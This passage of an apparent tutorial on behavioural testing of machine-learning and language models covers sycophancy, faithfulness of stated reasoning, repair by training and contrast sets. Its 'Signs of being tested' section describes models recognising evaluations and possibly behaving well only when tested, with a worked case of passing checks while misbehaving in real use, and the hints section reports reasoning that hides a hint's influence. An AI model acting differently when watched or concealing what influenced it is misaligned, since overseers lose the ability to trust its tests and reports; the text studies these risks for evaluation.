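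A bare challenge gives the model even less reason to change its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that models respond quite differently when the user phrases a view as a question instead of an assertion. The results of a test that uses only one script may therefore depend as much on the script's wording as on the model.

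### Hints and stated reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may rely on this text to see what influenced the answer. A tester can check whether it is a faithful account:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases where the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

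In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these runs, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to sycophancy.

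The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model might mention a hint and reject it, or mention it without admitting that it mattered. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, and two of them agreed barely more often than chance on the sycophancy hints.

Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The 41,832 runs are exactly one per model and question without a hint and one with each of the six hints, so the study had no baseline for how often answers change when the input stays the same. The temperature was zero, but as with the Feynman prompt, that doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. If an answer changed by chance, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be honest, but the test would count it as unfaithful.

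A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

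### Signs of being tested

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that can tell the difference, an ability known as evaluation awareness, might behave well only when it is being tested. To check for this, testers can present the same task with and without signs of an evaluation, such as a mention of grading, and require the model to behave the same way in both cases.

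Many models can tell evaluations from real use fairly well. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random transcript of real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

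The models may have responded partly to writing style. In a separate comparison, all six models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models. The experiment measures only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act differently. But Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed, so there is some evidence that recognising a test can affect how a model acts.

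If a model behaves the same in tests with and without obvious signs of testing, that is reassuring only if it classifies one of the two versions as real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of the tests in each version, it will misbehave in 2% of each and pass the check. In real use, it might classify only 5% of tasks as tests, so it would misbehave in 19% of all real tasks.

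In an experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence that the models weren't simply trying to please the user. But both versions told the model how its answer would be scored, so the experiment can't show what the models would do when nobody is grading them.

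A tester should therefore measure whether the model recognises a test in each version, as well as how it behaves. Asking the model directly may suggest to it that it is being tested, and a dishonest model could deny having noticed. With access to a model's internal numbers, researchers can train a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked better than chance in all six models it examined. If the classifier can't separate the two versions of a task, the model may still have behaved the same way in both only because it took both for tests, so the tester also needs to compare them with prompts from real use.

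## Training on failed tests, and what a pass then means

A developer who finds violations usually wants to remove them, often by training the model on the failed tests. This tends to lower the violation rate on similar tests, but the model may not improve on anything else and can even get worse.

### Ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is data augmentation, which adds the follow-up inputs to the training data. If the sentiment classifier labels a complaint correctly when it mentions "Denver" but incorrectly when it mentions "Boston" instead, the developer adds both versions with the label "negative". This requires a labelled source input and a valid transformation, because an invalid one would teach the model a wrong answer.

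A consistency loss needs no label. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and the developer adds a term that grows when the two outputs differ:

total loss = loss on labelled examples + λ × difference between M(x) and M(x′).

The weight λ sets how much consistency matters compared with accuracy. As the measure of difference, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, use the cross-entropy

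−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the model gives label k for the source and follow-up inputs. If the source output is 90% negative and 10% positive, a follow-up output of 60% and 40% costs 0.55, while an identical one costs 0.33. The cost is zero only if the model is completely certain of the same label both times. The always-positive classifier achieves this on every pair, so the first term of the total loss is essential.

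One loss term for directional expectation tests is −log(1 − e), where e is how far the output moved in the forbidden direction. If adding an insult raises the positive score from 0.60 to 0.75, e is 0.15 and the loss is 0.16. If the score falls or stays the same, the loss is zero, so this term doesn't teach the model to respond to the insult.

A developer can also leave the model alone and average its outputs over n versions of each input at run time:

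average output = (1/n) × (M(t₁(x)) + … + M(tₙ(x))).

For duplicate questions, averaging predictions over both orders guarantees the same result whichever question comes first, because swapping the questions only swaps the two terms in the average. Averaging over 31 rotations from −15° to 15° in 1° steps gives a weaker guarantee. Turning the image by 1° leaves 30 of the 31 terms the same (ignoring small errors from redrawing the image), so no probability can move by more than 1/31, or about 3 percentage points. Paraphrases don't form a fixed set, so averaging over a few doesn't guarantee a similar result for a new one.

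Finally, the developer can build the invariance into the model. Converting all text to lowercase prevents capitalization from affecting a classifier's output, but it also removes the distinction between "US" and "us".

| Repair | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Labels and training time | None for new inputs |
| Consistency loss | Extra runs during training, and a weight to choose | None for new inputs |
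| Averaging at run time | n runs for every request | Exact only if the transformation just reorders the versions |
| Built-in invariance | The model loses information | Exact for every input |

A lighter form of retraining may offer a middle option. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) find that harmless changes to a prompt systematically shift the outputs of a network's internal parts, and they fine-tune the model to remove this shift. They report that the method can certify a model against random changes, though it helps only under some conditions. Such a certificate doesn't rule out a rare change that causes a serious error.

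### Whether the repair carries over

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT models on CheckList's tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. In each of many training runs, they left out one behaviour (such as ignoring people's names), a whole capability (such as negation) or a whole type of test, and then tested the model on what they had left out. The table gives approximate pass rates for models trained on a mixture of these tests and ordinary examples. The rates come from published scores that combine the pass rate with ordinary accuracy.

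| Tests used for evaluation | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, before training on any | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| New cases of behaviours in the training data | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Behaviours left out | 89% | 70% | 58% |
| Capabilities left out | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| Test types left out | 60% | 64% | 51% |

A developer who held out only individual cases would see 97% on every task and might think the problems were solved, even though hardly any of the gain in reading comprehension carried over to other behaviours. Much more carried over in sentiment analysis, perhaps partly because the original model had seen only positive and negative movie reviews. The tests include tweets about airlines and a neutral label, so almost any of them would have taught the model something useful for the rest.

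Training on similar tests can make a model worse at a new one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained on only one of these kinds of pair may learn to give every pair with swapped names the same label.

When Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned the reading model on the tests alone, it still passed roughly 90% of them, but its share of exactly correct answers on the ordinary benchmark fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. With ordinary examples mixed in, the benchmark score was 83.4%. Some of the reading models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. Such answers pass most invariance tests because they seldom change.

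A sentiment model trained further on only invariance and directional expectation tests learned a similar shortcut. It labelled 95% of movie reviews negative, although only 47% were, and labelled almost none of CheckList's simple labelled sentences negative, although 43% were. The directional tests did little to prevent this because the original model's average confidence was already 0.97. It could hardly fail a test that only forbids a rise in confidence, so the loss was near zero from the start.

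Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. The models they used are old, but the distinction between new cases and new behaviours applies to newer models too.

### Results on language models

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, without labels. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats, and training treats the majority answer as correct. The method skips questions without a majority. A further loss term pulls the model's predictions for dissenting and less confident formats towards those of the confident majority.

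Across 11 data sets, the chance that two formats gave the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and the average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the majority vote, since training without the further term raised agreement just as much and the F1 score almost as much.

When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one data set and tested on another, agreement still rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by an average of 7.5 points. Agreement also improved on prompt formats left out of training, but these came from the same collection as the training formats and differed only in their templates. The study did not test typing errors or other kinds of change.

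When the majority answer is wrong, the method makes the model more consistently wrong. On a data set about word meanings, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Hejabi and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to testing unseen relations. Yan and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased instructions, then tested it on typing errors, word substitutions and other changes. Its accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than with ordinary instruction training, an encouraging but modest gain.

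Other studies test more limited kinds of transfer. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on one model's paraphrases and also improved on paraphrases by three other models. This shows that it hadn't just adapted to one model's style, but training and testing still used the same relation, invariance to paraphrasing. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrases made small models as consistent as much larger ones. It measures consistency by how much overall accuracy varies between wordings, which can miss changes to individual answers that cancel out.

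Any such experiment needs a comparison with ordinary training. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) includes one. The table gives its results for CodeLlama-7B, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Training | Original problems solved | Share of performance lost after changes | Changed problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 89.2% | About 3% |
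| Ordinary examples | 37.9% | 17.4% | About 31% |
| Changed examples | 37.5% | 12.0% | About 33% |

The middle row shows that ordinary training accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 3% to 33%, which we might otherwise credit entirely to the changed examples.

### When a model ignores too much

A model that has learned to ignore harmless changes may also ignore changes that alter the right answer. Researchers call this excessive invariance, and it can occur without any special training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) replaced the visible content of photographs without changing a classifier's scores for any of the 1,000 classes. They argue that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting labels, and because a few features are often enough for that, training doesn't push the model to use everything else that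 matters.

Built-in invariance can have the same effect. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, so slight noise rarely affects it. But this step can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, and the classifier then cannot tell them apart.

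Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why training against small changes leads to this problem. Let d(x, x′) measure the size of a change, and suppose a developer trains a model to ignore every change up to size ε. For a given input x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer:

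ε*(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ with a different correct label.

For example, suppose d counts the words that differ between two texts. Adding one word turns "The food was good" into "The food was not good" and switches the correct label, so ε* is 1. Rewriting the original as "We loved everything they served" changes almost every word but keeps the label. Training with ε below 1 does nothing to stop the model from mislabelling this rewrite, while training with ε of 1 or more requires the model to label "The food was not good" positive, so no value of ε prevents both mistakes.

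A better measure of size would solve the problem only if it placed every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone with such a measure could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits by making limited changes to test images to try to turn one digit into another, then asking 40 people to identify the resulting digits. One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, it would keep the correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with people on 63% of 100 automatically altered images within this limit, but on only 12% of 50 images altered by hand.

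People had given a new label to 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier's rates of agreement with people match the shares of images whose labels did not change, so it seems to have missed nearly every real change. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right answer stays the same.

An ordinary classifier agreed with people's new labels for the automatically generated images 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five classifiers designed to resist small changes. Some of the five had been designed for smaller or different changes. Training against larger changes made the problem worse, even outside the range used in training. Classifiers trained to ignore changes of up to 0.2 were already worse than an ordinary one at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more. Adding slightly rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but not enough to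 match the ordinary classifier.

This evidence comes from simple images, and the argument is about relations defined by the size of a change, whereas the relation in the city test depends on meaning. If every swap is valid, a model can pass the test without making any mistakes. But if 5% of the swaps change the right answer, training on them teaches the model to ignore those changes too, much as Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier learned to miss real insults.

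### Measuring it with contrast sets

To detect excessive invariance, a tester needs small changes that alter the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test examples in this way. For example, changing "Two similarly-colored dogs" to "Three similarly-colored dogs" in a description of a photograph could make a true statement false. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

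A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. The table shows results for some of the ten data sets:

| Task | Original score | Score on edited versions | Sets entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Whether a view supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8% |
| Reading with numerical reasoning | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Finding what a phrase describes | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

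In the movie review task, each set pairs an original review with one edited version. The model got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. If its accuracy on the originals was close to 93.8%, it almost never got both wrong, so in nearly all these pairs it gave the same label to two reviews with opposite meanings, which an invariance test would count as a pass.

The last row shows an even clearer case. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demand. A parser that chose between these two readings at random would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The tested parser did so 17.3% of the time, so it apparently based its reading on the words before the phrase and rarely changed it when the phrase changed.

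Low scores could also mean that the edited examples are harder or badly labelled. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four data sets by having people who had not written the edits answer both the original and edited versions. Human accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the movie reviews but by 6.8 points on one reading task, so some of the model's drop on that task may come from the examples rather than the model.

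Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. A few hundred would be worth the time for a developer who wants to train on an invariance test. If the violation rate and the contrast score both fall, the model has probably become less sensitive to meaning. A good contrast score doesn't prove that the model is right about other edits.

### Judging the suite

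The number of relations in a suite is a poor measure of its quality, since 20 relations that all alter spelling may detect the same weakness 20 times. A tester learns more by planting faults and counting how many the suite detects, as researchers did with Weka's code. For a trained model, the tester can plant a fault in the training data. One copy of the sentiment classifier might be trained on tweets in which every tweet mentioning "Denver" is labeled negative, and another on tweets with every "not" removed. The suite detects a fault if it reports clearly more violations for the faulty copy than for a normal one.

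Each planted fault requires another training run, and testers can only plant faults they have thought of. A high detection rate is therefore better evidence about known kinds of fault than unknown ones, but a low rate is a clear reason to add different relations.

A developer who plans to train on violations should first hold some relations out of training. Luz de Araujo and Roth's results suggest holding out whole capabilities, because success on new cases of a familiar behaviour is weak evidence of success on other behaviours. The held-out tests should include some that require the output to change, so that a model can't pass them all by ignoring its input.

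### Rerunning the suite after a change

Terragni suggests rerunning the same tests whenever a model changes, which software engineers call regression testing. The developer should compare individual tests as well as the totals. If the old version has 120 violations in 1,000 pairs and the new one has 110, the update may have fixed 70 violations and caused 60 new ones. A split at least this uneven would be quite likely by chance even if the update had no overall effect, so the lower total isn't good evidence of progress. The 60 new violations may still matter, especially if they affect one group of users.

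Many more individual answers can change than the change in total accuracy suggests. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrasing typically moved accuracy by no more than 5%, but up to 23% of answers switched between right and wrong. These figures are for paraphrasing, but a total can hide changes in the same way when a model is updated.

Besides rerunning the old inputs, it helps to add fresh ones each time, because developers may gradually adapt the model to the old ones.

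### When a pass stops being evidence

How much a pass tells us depends on how the developer has already used the tests:

| Earlier use of the tests | What a pass still supports |
|---|---|
| Training on the same cases | The model has learned those cases |
| Training on other cases from the same templates | The model handles those templates |
| Training on other behaviours within the same capability | The model may have improved at that capability |
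| Choosing between versions of the model | The model does fairly well, but probably less well than the result suggests |
| None | The model does about this well on similar inputs |

Choosing between versions by their test results can make the violation rate look too low, even if no test enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 12%, and tests each on its own random sample of 1,000 pairs. By chance, the best version will show a rate of about 10%. Testing that version on new pairs would remove this bias, but if the developer uses the new results to pick another version, those pairs become part of the selection too.

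A language model may also have seen public tests in its training data without the developer's knowledge. But a violation is still evidence of an error, even after training on the suite, if the transformation and the comparison are valid.
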